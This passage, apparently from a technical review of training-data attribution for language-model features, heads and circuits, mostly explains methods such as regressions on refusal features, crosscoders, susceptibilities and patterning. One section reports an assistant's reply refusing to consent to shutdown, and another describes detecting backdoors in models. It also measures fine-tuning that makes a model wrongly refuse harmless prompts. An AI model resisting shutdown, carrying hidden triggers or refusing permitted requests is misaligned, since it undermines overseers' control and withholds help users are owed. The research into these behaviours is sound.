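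Now suppose the step leaves the refusal values unchanged but raises the feature's activation on the second prompt from 2 to 2.5. The coefficient falls by about 0.14, to $8.5/8.25 \approx 1.03$. Because the higher activation came with no increase in refusal, each unit of activation now predicts less refusal.

Influence on a coefficient therefore differs from influence on the feature, because a text can strengthen the feature while lowering its coefficient, or raise the coefficient without changing the feature.

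A third change shows a weakness of the regression. If both refusal values rise by 1, to 2 and 4, the coefficient rises by 0.5, to $10/6 \approx 1.67$, even though the gap between the two prompts is unchanged and the feature is no better at telling them apart. This happens because the regression has no intercept, a constant term that could account for an increase shared by both prompts. With an intercept, the coefficient would have stayed the same.

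### What the coefficients measure

Habibi and colleagues also fit their regressions without an intercept, so the predicted log-probability of refusal is 0 (certain refusal) when all 75 features are inactive. The feature terms have to account for the entire gap between 0 and the actual log-probabilities, so a feature that is active on many prompts can get a negative coefficient even if it is unrelated to refusal.

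Most of the largest coefficients are negative, including those of features that detect harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues attribute this, for several features, to the model's failure to refuse such requests reliably. They have direct evidence for one feature, which responds to generalisations about religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. The missing intercept could partly explain the other features' negative coefficients.

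The largest positive coefficient is also misleading. In five of six regressions, it belongs to a feature for ordinary informational requests, and that feature correlates negatively with refusal. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the positive coefficient offsets the negative coefficients of the other features.

To test the regressions, they chose the predicted log-probability threshold that best separated refusals from other responses, then measured accuracy on held-out prompts.

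| Evaluation prompts | Number | Test accuracy | Always predicting the commoner response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,326 | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half of them refused | 3,986 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Harmful and harmless | 5,000 | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The regression captures some of the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and those it answers. On the mixed prompts, it barely beats a rule that ignores the features. It can easily miss training pairs that affect refusal in ways the 75 features don't capture.

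The thresholds are also strangely low. They lie between −25 and −29, and a log-probability of −28 corresponds to less than one chance in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues say that the log-probabilities are low even for prompts the model refuses, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the original model gives "I can't" an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts.

### Spill-over between features

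All 200 training pairs, including those that answer harmless prompts, made the religious and ethnic feature a stronger predictor of refusal. Splitting the effect into its two pathways showed that the refusals and the harmless answers changed the feature's activations by similar amounts. The refusals had a larger total effect because they raised the log-probability of "I can't" more.

Single pairs also moved features that had little to do with their content. One pair, which contains a refusal of the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog", raised the coefficient of a feature for violent scenes by 0.30, as expected. But it also raised the coefficient of the religious and ethnic feature by 0.53 and that of a feature for trivia and productivity questions by 0.94, and it lowered that of a feature for copyright requests by 0.13. Habibi and colleagues regard such spill-over as the most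 useful thing their method detects, because training on one kind of harm can have effects that do not show up in the loss.

Some spill-over is likely because all these features depend on shared weights. But the regression would produce much the same pattern if a refusal merely made "I can't" more likely everywhere, because without an intercept it spreads any general rise over the coefficients. Repeating the analysis with an intercept would show how much spill-over remains.

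Habibi and colleagues also use the shifts to find training pairs that may teach the model unintended behavior. One pair, involving the refusal of a sexual question, had its largest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information, raising that feature's coefficient by 2.37. The researchers suggest that the model may be learning to give less information in general. But this shift was less than half a standard deviation above the average effect of all 200 pairs on that feature, so it is weak evidence about this pair.

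For an overall score, they multiply each coefficient's change by its current value and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_j \Delta w_j\, w_j.$$

A positive score means the pair reinforces the existing policy, which is different from making refusal more likely. For example, if a pair raises a coefficient from −3 to −2.5, the regression predicts more refusal, but the change contributes −1.5 to the score.

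The scores also depend on the evaluation prompts. The rankings of training pairs were similar for the two larger sets of harmful prompts, with a correlation of 0.86, although those sets share many prompts. The rankings were much less stable across three random sets of 2,000 prompts, and even the sign of the average difference between refusals and harmless answers varied.

### Removing the flagged training pairs

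Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the 200 pairs, with and without the pairs their method flagged. An automatic rule flagged 86 pairs whose scores contradicted their labels. For a second version, two of the researchers reviewed the 48 refusals that had moved the policy most strongly in the unexpected direction. They removed the 34 for which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the prompt and pushed in the right direction.

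A language model judged the responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without automatically flagged pairs | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without pairs flagged by reviewers | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Removing the 34 reviewed pairs raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine more correct responses, almost entirely by reducing wrongful refusals. The original model was still slightly more accurate because it refused so few harmless prompts. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't" across 5,000 prompts, the gain over training on all pairs was 2.4 points. The automatic rule made little difference on either measure.

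All 34 pairs that the reviewers removed were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 harmless answers. A model trained on fewer refusals may refuse less regardless of which ones are removed. Removing 34 refusals at random would test this, but Habibi and colleagues did not run that control. They also used only one random seed, and the prompts they used to select the pairs overlapped with those they used to evaluate the models. They acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. Even if further tests confirm it, the result would be partly due to the reviewers' judgment, because they considered each pair's content as well as its scores.

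Instead of using ridge regression to measure a feature's link to refusal, a researcher could set the feature to zero, as Liu and Deng do, and record how far the log-probability of "I can't" falls. The average drop over prompts could serve as the unit score. It would measure the feature's effect on the model instead of what the feature predicts, and a general rise in refusals would largely cancel out because it affects the log-probability both with and without the feature.

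### Dating features with crosscoders

Tracing how a feature formed also requires knowing when it formed. Fitting a separate SAE at each checkpoint doesn't work well, because matching features between checkpoints is prone to error. Each SAE numbers its features differently and may not find the same ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding matrix changes during pretraining, cites evidence from Paulo and Belrose (2026) that SAEs fitted with different random seeds learn partly different features.

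A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints at once. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint but a single shared set of features. It approximates the activation at checkpoint $c$ as

$$h^{(c)}(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i^{(c)},$$

leaving out a constant term. The strength $\alpha_i(x)$ is the same at every checkpoint, while the direction $\phi_i^{(c)}$ can change. Training the crosscoder minimises the average reconstruction error across checkpoints, with a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero.

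The length of $\phi_i^{(c)}$ measures how much feature $i$ contributes at each checkpoint. If it is 0.02 at step 500, 0.03 at step 1,000, 0.6 at step 2,000 and 0.8 at step 4,000, the feature formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Learning to Read Out* points out that, in its version of the method, one can rescale all of a feature's lengths together without changing the fit, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful, not a single value such as the final 0.8.

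In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. Most features began to form around a particular point, and more complex ones appeared later. The researchers also used feature attribution to connect these changes causally to the model's performance on other tasks. They related the results to earlier evidence that transformers learn in two stages, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

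These dates don't identify which training documents formed a feature. A crosscoder receives only the activations from each checkpoint, usually on the same sample of text, so every document the model processed between checkpoints remains a candidate. If most features start to form at about the same time, they share most of those candidates, and the dates can't separate the texts behind a LaTeX feature from those behind a feature for calendar dates.

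But a crosscoder could supply two things that attribution needs. The lengths give a formation window, just as the prefix-matching score does for an induction head. The crosscoder also has encoder weights for each checkpoint, which a researcher could use in $f_{\text{dir}}$ in place of an encoder column fitted to the finished model. That column may point in a direction that represented something else, or nothing, while the feature was forming.

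Crosscoders could also help with retraining tests. Suppose that masking the texts traced to the LaTeX feature lowers the feature's activation in the retrained model. The model may have learned less about LaTeX, or it may represent LaTeX along a slightly different direction that the old SAE detects poorly. Fitting a new SAE wouldn't show which explanation is right, because its dictionary could differ from the old one by chance. A crosscoder fitted to the original model, the retrained model and a control model trained with random texts masked would let the same feature have a different direction in each model.

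### The same model with a different dictionary

Li's experiments show how much an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed. He fitted TopK SAEs with 16,384 features to two layers of Pythia-70M, using six seeds. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, and in the first of the two layers each left about 11% of the variance unexplained. But only 20% of the decoder directions in one SAE had a good match in a single direction of another. The rest could be matched only by combining several directions, or had no close match.

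The six SAEs share the same language model and training data, so the model's training texts can't explain why one dictionary has a feature that another lacks. The origin of "feature 9500" therefore depends partly on one SAE's random seed. The problem is worst for attribution to the SAE's own weights because those weights, unlike the language model's, vary between seeds.

Attribution to a fixed direction is less fragile, because influence is linear in the score. If an encoder column in one SAE is a combination of columns in another, $e_A = 0.7\,e_1 + 0.5\,e_2$, then the influence of any text on $f_{\text{dir}}$ combines in the same way:

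$$\mathcal{I}_A(z) = 0.7\,\mathcal{I}_1(z) + 0.5\,\mathcal{I}_2(z).$$

A text with influences of 2 and −1 on the second SAE's features has an influence of 0.9 on the first SAE's feature. This calculation requires the same test texts and positions for all three scores, and it is only as accurate as the combination itself. It also fails for activations after a TopK cutoff, because they are not linear. Within these limits, a text's influence on a given direction depends on the model and not on which dictionary supplied the direction, though the choice of that direction over its neighbours remains arbitrary.

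Each regression coefficient in Symbolic MDA depends on which other features are in the regression, so a different dictionary could change the coefficient of a feature that both dictionaries share. Habibi and colleagues used a single SAE, and their stability checks varied only the evaluation prompts.

The training texts a feature is traced to may also depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary. A small SAE might have one LaTeX feature where a larger one has separate features for equations, tables and references, an effect known as feature splitting. Tracing the broad feature might lead to mathematical papers in general, while tracing the feature for references might lead to bibliographies. Both results could be correct, because there is no single LaTeX feature to trace. No one appears to have tested how much the traced texts change with dictionary size.

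Some features also combine unrelated things. One of the 75 features in Symbolic MDA responds to conspiracy theories in harmful prompts and to requests for email subject lines in harmless ones. Scoring it on conspiracy theories would probably lead to different training texts than scoring it on emails. If another dictionary had a separate feature for each use, there would be no common origin to find.

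Refitting the SAE with several seeds and sizes would show which results depend on the dictionary. For each SAE, the researcher would find the feature, or combination of features, that best matches the original direction, then repeat the attribution on the same test texts. The language model would not need retraining. If the rankings of training examples agreed, the result would at least not be an artifact of one dictionary, and it would be worth testing by changing the training data.

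## Tracing whole circuits

A circuit is harder to trace than a single head or feature because its units depend on one another. A training text can improve the induction circuit by changing the induction head, the previous-token head that feeds it, or both.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let $a$ be the weights of a previous-token head and $b$ the weights of an induction head that reads its output. The induction head's score $f$ depends on both, because its keys contain what the previous-token head has written. If a training step changes the weights by $\delta a$ and $\delta b$, the score changes by approximately

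$$\Delta f \approx \underbrace{\nabla_b f\cdot\delta b}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\nabla_a f\cdot\delta a}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

MDA calculates only the direct term. Adding the previous-token head's weights to $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ would include the indirect term, but Chen and colleagues rejected such sums for mixing two reasons a text can change the previous-token head.

For example, an XML file full of repeated strings and a page of prose full of stock phrases might both improve the previous-token head. The prose improves the head because the last two words of a phrase help to predict the next one, whether or not the model has an induction head. The XML file improves it mainly through the induction head, which copies more accurately when it receives cleaner information about previous tokens. If the indirect term is 0.4 for both texts, they count equally in the sum, even though removing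 the induction head would eliminate most of the XML file's 0.4 and leave the prose's unchanged.

In principle, a researcher could separate the two by computing each text's gradient on the previous-token head twice, once normally and once with the path through the induction head blocked. This is manageable for two heads. But Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 23 trillion paths that pass through at most one head per layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods for decomposing a model's computation may help, and leave the problem to future work.

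Neither term covers delayed effects. For example, a text that improved only the previous-token head at step 500 could speed up the formation of the induction head at step 1,500 by changing what the model learns from other texts.

Researchers could retrain the model to measure how much of a text's effect is direct. They could hold chosen activations fixed, as Singh and colleagues did, to give the model a perfect previous-token head from the first step. They could then repeat the texts that MDA ranks highest for the induction head. If those texts still made the induction head form sooner, the effect could not come from a better previous-token head.

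### Heads that trade roles

Tracing a circuit also assumes that the same heads form it in the original and altered runs. That held in Pythia-14M but not in Pythia-160M, where some heads traded roles. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have redundant heads that can replace one another. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, while Pythia-14M has 24. But each condition had only one training run, so it is unclear whether the exchanges depend on model size or chance.

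If heads can replace one another, a list of heads is a poor definition of a circuit for tracing. Chen and colleagues also cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), by Xi Chen and other researchers, as evidence that structurally distinct circuits can implement one abstract mechanism. They see their own results as consistent with this, because the texts selected for one induction head also affected the others. But those heads all perform the same operation in the same way. Tracing is harder when a model has two different circuits for one task, because each might depend on different training data. Scoring training examples for only one circuit would then miss some of the data behind the ability.

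### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how every attention head responds to many kinds of text, then looks for heads that respond alike, without choosing a circuit in advance.

Their measure, the susceptibility, is the rate at which some property of the model would change if the training data shifted slightly. Suppose the data distribution moves from $q$ towards another distribution $q'$, such as computer code:

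$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

The calculation uses the same distribution over nearby weights as the Bayesian influence function, but with $L_h$, the average loss on $q_h$, as the loss. The product $n\beta$ again sets how strongly this loss constrains the weights. The susceptibility of a quantity $\phi$ is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\right|_{h=0} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi,\; L' - L\big),$$

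where $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is the average of $\phi$ over these weights, $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on $q'$. The second equality follows from differentiating the average, since $L_h = L + h(L' - L)$. If $q'$ consists of one token $y$ after one context $x$, with loss $\ell_{xy}$, the result is a susceptibility for that token:

$$\chi_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big).$$

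If $\phi$ were the loss on a test example, this would be a form of Bayesian influence. Baker and colleagues instead define $\phi$ for each head as the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. Their method does not require defining what the head does, whereas MDA needs a score such as $f_{\text{ind}}$. Like MDA, it ignores changes in the heads that feed into the one being studied.

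For example, suppose three sampled settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.01 and 0.02. If they raise the loss on a certain token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, that token's susceptibility is about −0.002. If they lower the loss on another token by the same amounts, that token's susceptibility is about +0.002. Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" a token when the value is negative, because damaging the head makes that token harder to predict, and that it suppresses the token when the value is positive. They apply these labels after subtracting each head's average, so the sign is relative to other tokens.

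### Which heads respond to which text

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for a 3-million-parameter transformer trained on the Pile. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including code, legal opinions and emails. The resulting table has a row for each token in its context and a column for each head.

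They then applied principal component analysis to each of the two layers separately. This method summarises such a table by a few patterns of variation, called components. Each component assigns a number to every head and every token. Heads whose numbers have the same sign tend to respond to the same tokens in the same direction.

The first component explained 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. The second component, PC2, explained only 1.83% in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1, but it separated word endings from induction patterns. Baker and colleagues defined an induction pattern as a repeated pair of tokens in which the second follows the first at most 5% of the time in general, which excludes most stock phrases.

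Earlier ablation experiments on the same model had identified heads 6 and 7 in layer 1 as induction heads. They work with two previous-token heads in layer 0 (heads 1 and 4) and a head that attends to the current token (head 5). PC2 had positive values for these five heads and negative values for the other eleven. If the signs were random, a match this good would occur about once in 16,000 tries, even counting matches with all the signs flipped in one or both layers. PC2 also picked out the induction circuit in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different seeds.

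The third component was less clear. It was associated with closing brackets and had positive values for five heads. Earlier work had linked three of these heads to bracket matching.

PC2 also shows that the other heads oppose the circuit. On induction patterns, the circuit tends to promote the repeated token while the other heads suppress it, and on word endings the roles are reversed. Tracing only the induction head would miss this opposition.

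For individual tokens, a head's susceptibility barely correlated with the change in loss when the researchers ablated that head, which complicates the interpretation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities carry information that ablation does not. Noise could also produce a low correlation, but it would not explain why PC2 recovers the circuit in four separately trained models. The two measures may differ because ablation removes a head completely, whereas a susceptibility reflects small changes around the head's trained weights.

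### From association to formation

These results associate a group of heads with a kind of text, but they do not show that this text formed the heads. Baker and colleagues calculated the token susceptibilities at step 49,900 of 50,000, and they could have done the same with text the model had never trained on.

The analysis also doesn't show that the heads form a circuit. The researchers analysed each layer separately, so they matched the heads in layer 0 with those in layer 1 only by the text that both groups respond to. Two heads could respond to the same text without either reading the other's output. The evidence that these five heads work together comes from the earlier experiments.

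### Choosing data to change a circuit

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet specify a response from the model and use susceptibilities to calculate the change in the data that should produce it. This reverses the calculation that predicts the model's response to a given change in the data.

Let $\mu$ list the average value of $\phi$ for every head, and let $h$ list the extra weight given to each token in the training data. If $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with one row per head and one column per token, then for small changes

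$$d\mu = \chi\, dh,$$

leaving out a constant factor. There are far more tokens than heads, so many different data changes would produce the same $d\mu$. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. Minimising $\lVert dh\rVert^2$ subject to $\chi\,dh = d\mu_{\text{target}}$ gives a solution of the form $dh = \chi^\top v$ for some list of numbers $v$, one per head. Substituting this into the constraint gives $v = (\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu_{\text{target}}$, so

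$$dh = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\,d\mu_{\text{target}} = \chi^\dagger\, d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The matrix $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which exists even when $\chi\chi^\top$ has no inverse.

For example, suppose there are two heads and three tokens, with susceptibilities

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula gives $dh = (0.4,\, 0,\, 0.2)$ as the change that raises the first head's value by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding 0.5 to the first token's weight would have the same effect, but that change is slightly larger, with a sum of squares of 0.25 instead of 0.20.

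The solution is simpler if the target is one of the patterns in the matrix. A singular value decomposition writes $\chi$ as a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, each of which pairs a pattern across heads, $u_k$, with a pattern across tokens, $v_k$, with connection strength $\sigma_k$. If the target is $u_k$, the solution is $dh = v_k/\sigma_k$. To change the induction circuit, one therefore reweights tokens according to their values on PC2.

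A weak connection requires a large change in the data. In this model, with all 16 heads analysed together, the first principal component explained 95.8% of the variance and the second explained 2.2%. By this formula, a shift along the second component needs a data change about 6.5 times as large as an equal shift along the first does. The formula assumes very small changes, so it may be least accurate for the circuits that are hardest to move.

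### Reweighting induction patterns

Wang and Murfet tested the method on the model that Baker and colleagues studied. They used the original trained model to calculate susceptibilities for every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text, then projected each onto PC2. In one example, a biology abstract, rare terms had the strongest induction values, starting from their second appearance. This agrees with MDA's finding that repeated, otherwise unpredictable strings have the most influence on induction heads.

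They then trained new models on the same text for up to about 20,000 steps, multiplying each token's loss by a weight. Tokens with a PC2 value below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the run. Tokens with a value above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually between the two thresholds. They trained four models for each setting.

| Weight on strong induction tokens | Effect on the induction circuit |
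|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed, and susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of normal |
| 1 (unaltered) | One induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Earlier formation and higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Earlier formation, higher scores and often three induction heads |

The previous-token heads changed in a similar way, so a single reweighting affected both parts of the circuit, but this result does not show how. The data may have trained the previous-token heads directly, or a stronger induction head may have meant that improving them reduced the loss more. The number of heads also changed, which could not have been detected from a score for a single head.

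The reweighting affected other parts of the model too. When the strong induction tokens had a weight of 0, the heads responded differently to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the unaltered model had the lowest loss and the model without these tokens had the highest.

The experiment has no control that applies the same amount of reweighting to other tokens. Wang and Murfet also did not compare PC2 with a simpler rule, such as upweighting every repeated pair of tokens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used such a rule and sped up the formation of induction heads without calculating a susceptibility for each token. The results therefore show that PC2 identifies effective data, but not that researchers need PC2 to find it.

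The effect of timing also remains unclear. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, upweighting at the start of training delayed the heads' formation. Wang and Murfet applied their fourfold weight from the start of training to the end, and the heads formed sooner. The benefit of later upweighting may have outweighed any early harm, or the two studies' selection rules may have picked different tokens.

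Wang and Murfet ran two simpler experiments to test whether changes in the data could remove or create structure. They mapped tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities lay close together. In the original model's map, spaces formed a "fin" ordered by how many spaces came before them. When they trained a model on text with each run of spaces shortened to a single space, the fin broke up. They then replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of 1 to 50 brackets, and a similar fin appeared for brackets.

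They chose both changes by hand, without the patterning equation. The bracket result is also hard to interpret because they mapped the new model on the altered text, which contains long runs of brackets, but mapped the original model on ordinary text. Mapping the original model on the altered text would show whether the fin came from training or from the text used to draw the map.

### Choosing between two solutions

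Wang and Murfet's other main experiment concerned models that can solve the same training task in two different ways. Following Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), they trained small transformers to decide whether sequences of up to 40 parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a counting model accepts them.

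Both rules reach zero training loss, so singular learning theory predicts that training will settle on the one with the lower complexity $\lambda$, also known as the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set. Halving the permitted excess loss shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of about $2^\lambda$. With $n$ training examples, the theory favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions by odds of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity. For the 200,000 examples used here, a difference of 1 would mean odds of 200,000 to 1. But the original data produced models of both kinds. The difference in complexity may be very small, or ordinary training may follow the theory only loosely.

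To favour nesting, the data should lower the complexity of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution. The matrix $\chi$ now has two rows, $\chi^{N}$ for nesting and $\chi^{C}$ for counting, which hold the effect of each training sequence on the complexity of each solution. If the rows are orthogonal and equally long, the patterning equation reduces to

$$dh \propto \chi^{C} - \chi^{N}.$$

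Sequences that complicate counting more than nesting should receive extra weight.

Wang and Murfet calculated susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 existing models. They compared the three models that had most clearly learned nesting with the three that had most clearly learned counting, and found two recognisable types of sequence at the extremes:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(()()))). These should make nesting more complex and so favour counting.
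- "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))()()". These should make counting more complex and so favour nesting.

They generated thousands of new sequences of each type and used them to replace many of the incorrect sequences in the training data. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, with ten initialisations and ten data orders. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the sequences missing from training, which is near 0 for a counting model and near 1 for a nesting model.

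| Training data | Average accuracy | Measured change in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | Fell for both, most for nesting |

The "almost nested" data worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" data shifted the models towards nesting. It was supposed to do this by making counting more complex, but it made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear approximation, since they had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect sequences and added 76,000 new ones, including copies.

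They also attribute this dataset's smaller effect to how common such sequences already were. About 3,700 of every 100,000 randomly generated sequences are "almost equal", compared with about 500 that are "almost nested", so extra copies add less new information.

This is stronger evidence about the training data than the induction experiment provides, because the two interventions pushed the models in opposite directions, which a general disturbance to training would be unlikely to do. But the researchers did not test near-miss sequences chosen without susceptibilities, so a person who understood the two rules might have designed equally effective data.

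Both main experiments also started from models that already had the structure being studied. The induction experiment used a model with an induction circuit, and the parenthesis experiment used examples of both solutions. The method has not yet produced a circuit that no earlier model had developed.

### Cost, scale and proof

The approaches differ greatly in how much computation they need and in how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

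| | MDA | Susceptibilities | Patterning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One head with a defined function | All heads, with no function defined | A desired change in the model |
| Result | A ranking of training texts | Groups of heads matched with kinds of text | New weights for the training data |
| Reported cost | 11.6 GPU-hours at 14M parameters, 384 at 7B | About $2,000 at 410M parameters, $5,000 at 1.4B, for one checkpoint | About 500 times the cost of training the 3M model |
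| Largest model analysed | 7B | 1.4B | 3M |
| Largest model retrained | 160M | None | 3M |

Most of the compute in patterning goes to repeated sampling. For each of the 16 heads, Wang and Murfet ran four chains of 300 samples and measured the loss on every training text at each sample. That is 19,200 forward passes per text, whereas MDA needs a single gradient. The sampling gave them a value for every token and every head.

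They expect susceptibilities to require less computation relative to training in larger models. Training computation grows roughly with the square of model size, while the computation for susceptibilities at one checkpoint grows linearly if the number of components stays the same. They also propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities instead of sampling them for every text. Baker and colleagues see no major computational obstacle up to 10 billion parameters, but they do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal more complex structures in larger models. There is some evidence that the responses stay interpretable at a slightly larger scale. Wang and Murfet report that Gordon and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found that half of the groups matched SAE features from Pythia-70M.

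In their retraining experiments on patterning, Wang and Murfet used four models per setting for the induction circuit and 100 per dataset for the parentheses, so the effects are unlikely to depend on one seed, but they had no matched controls. Chen and colleagues retrained with random and matched controls to test MDA, but used a single seed. Running patterning with matched controls and MDA with several seeds would fill these gaps. Tests on a circuit should also measure the previous-token heads and the total induction score across the model.

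## What unit-level attribution adds to output-level attribution and circuit analysis

To use MDA, a researcher has to find a unit, work out what it does and write a score for it, whereas output-level attribution requires only a response to explain. The extra work is worthwhile if it yields something that output-level attribution and circuit analysis could not provide even when used together.

### What output-level attribution already reveals

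Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down back to the training texts that most influenced it. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but hardly any of its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the reply but dealt with similar themes. One was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

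Anthropic's summary of the work describes a similar change across languages. The researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten most influential English texts affected the translations. The effect grew considerably with model size. An English text can influence a Turkish reply only through weights used for both languages, so larger models probably share more of their internal machinery between languages. The method also exposed a limit on generalisation, because a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in reverse order.

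Influence functions can also indicate where in the network a text has its effect. If the curvature approximation treats each layer separately, a text's total influence is a sum over layers:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \sum_\ell \mathcal{I}_\ell(z).$$

Influence was spread about evenly across the layers when averaged over many queries, but for single queries it was often concentrated in a few layers. The lowest and highest layers captured detailed wording, while the middle layers captured themes.

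In principle, a researcher could divide this sum further, into terms for single attention heads. The term for an induction head would rank texts by how much they change the output through that head, but the ranking would still depend on the chosen output. MDA's score instead averages over random sequences, so it differs from this per-head method in its target as well as in its choice of weights.

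### Influence as a sign of shared mechanism

If two outputs rely on the same mechanism, a change to the weights that damages one should usually damage the other. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses this idea to group inputs. It calculates the covariance between the losses for each pair of inputs, using the sampling method behind the Bayesian influence function. In theory, this covariance is zero for two tasks that depend on entirely separate weights.

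In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps around at 97, and compared 10,000 problems. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those between problems of the same kind were much larger. On a map of the results, addition and division formed separate clusters. Division problems with a dividend of zero, whose answer is always zero, formed a small third cluster.

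This separation is weak evidence of separate circuits, because each task had its own input vocabulary. The two kinds of problem would have used different token embeddings even if every later layer had processed them in the same way. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the model well enough to show that its mechanisms are separate. The third cluster is more informative in one respect, because its problems share a vocabulary with the other divisions, but they also share an answer. A better test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and use ablation to check whether the model solves them with different components.

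*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a similar calculation to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might answer "airplane" because a picture shows an airplane, or because it contains the trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern. The method perturbs the weights and measures how closely the loss on the model's own answer correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that an unusual mechanism produced the answer.

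On a benchmark of backdoored image models, the method averaged a Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it gave a triggered input a more suspicious score than a normal one at least 98% of the time. It worked even when the backdoor was disguised from methods that inspect activations. There is also preliminary evidence that it can distinguish several unusual mechanisms within one model.

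Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared each input with trusted examples rather than training data, but the same calculation could group training examples. Output-level influence may therefore separate mechanisms that nobody has identified, which weakens the argument that separating them requires a unit-level target. However, a researcher cannot tell from a low correlation what either mechanism does, and still has to examine the inputs or the model's components to learn that one of them detects a checkerboard.

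### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, provide the most direct comparison between an output-level target and an internal one. The usual target is the loss on one response, which reflects the response's wording and subject as well as the behaviour of interest. Concept Influence replaces this loss with the strength of a chosen direction $v$ in the activations $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

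$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

(The paper omits the minus sign, but without it a positive value would mean the text weakens the direction.) The direction can come from an SAE or a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations. The main experiments use directions for character traits from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen et al., 2025).

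Concept Influence is a kind of unit-level attribution because its target has the same form as $f_{\text{dir}}$, the score for an SAE feature with a fixed direction. It still needs a test example, $x_{\text{test}}$. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's responses that a language model rated highest for the trait. The target depends only on weights up to layer $\ell$, so a text that changes only how later layers use the direction has no influence on it.

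### From influence to a simple projection

Two cheaper methods follow from simplifying the formula. The chain rule splits each gradient into a part for the activations and a Jacobian $J$, which describes how the activations respond to the weights. If the curvature matrix is replaced by the identity, the influence becomes

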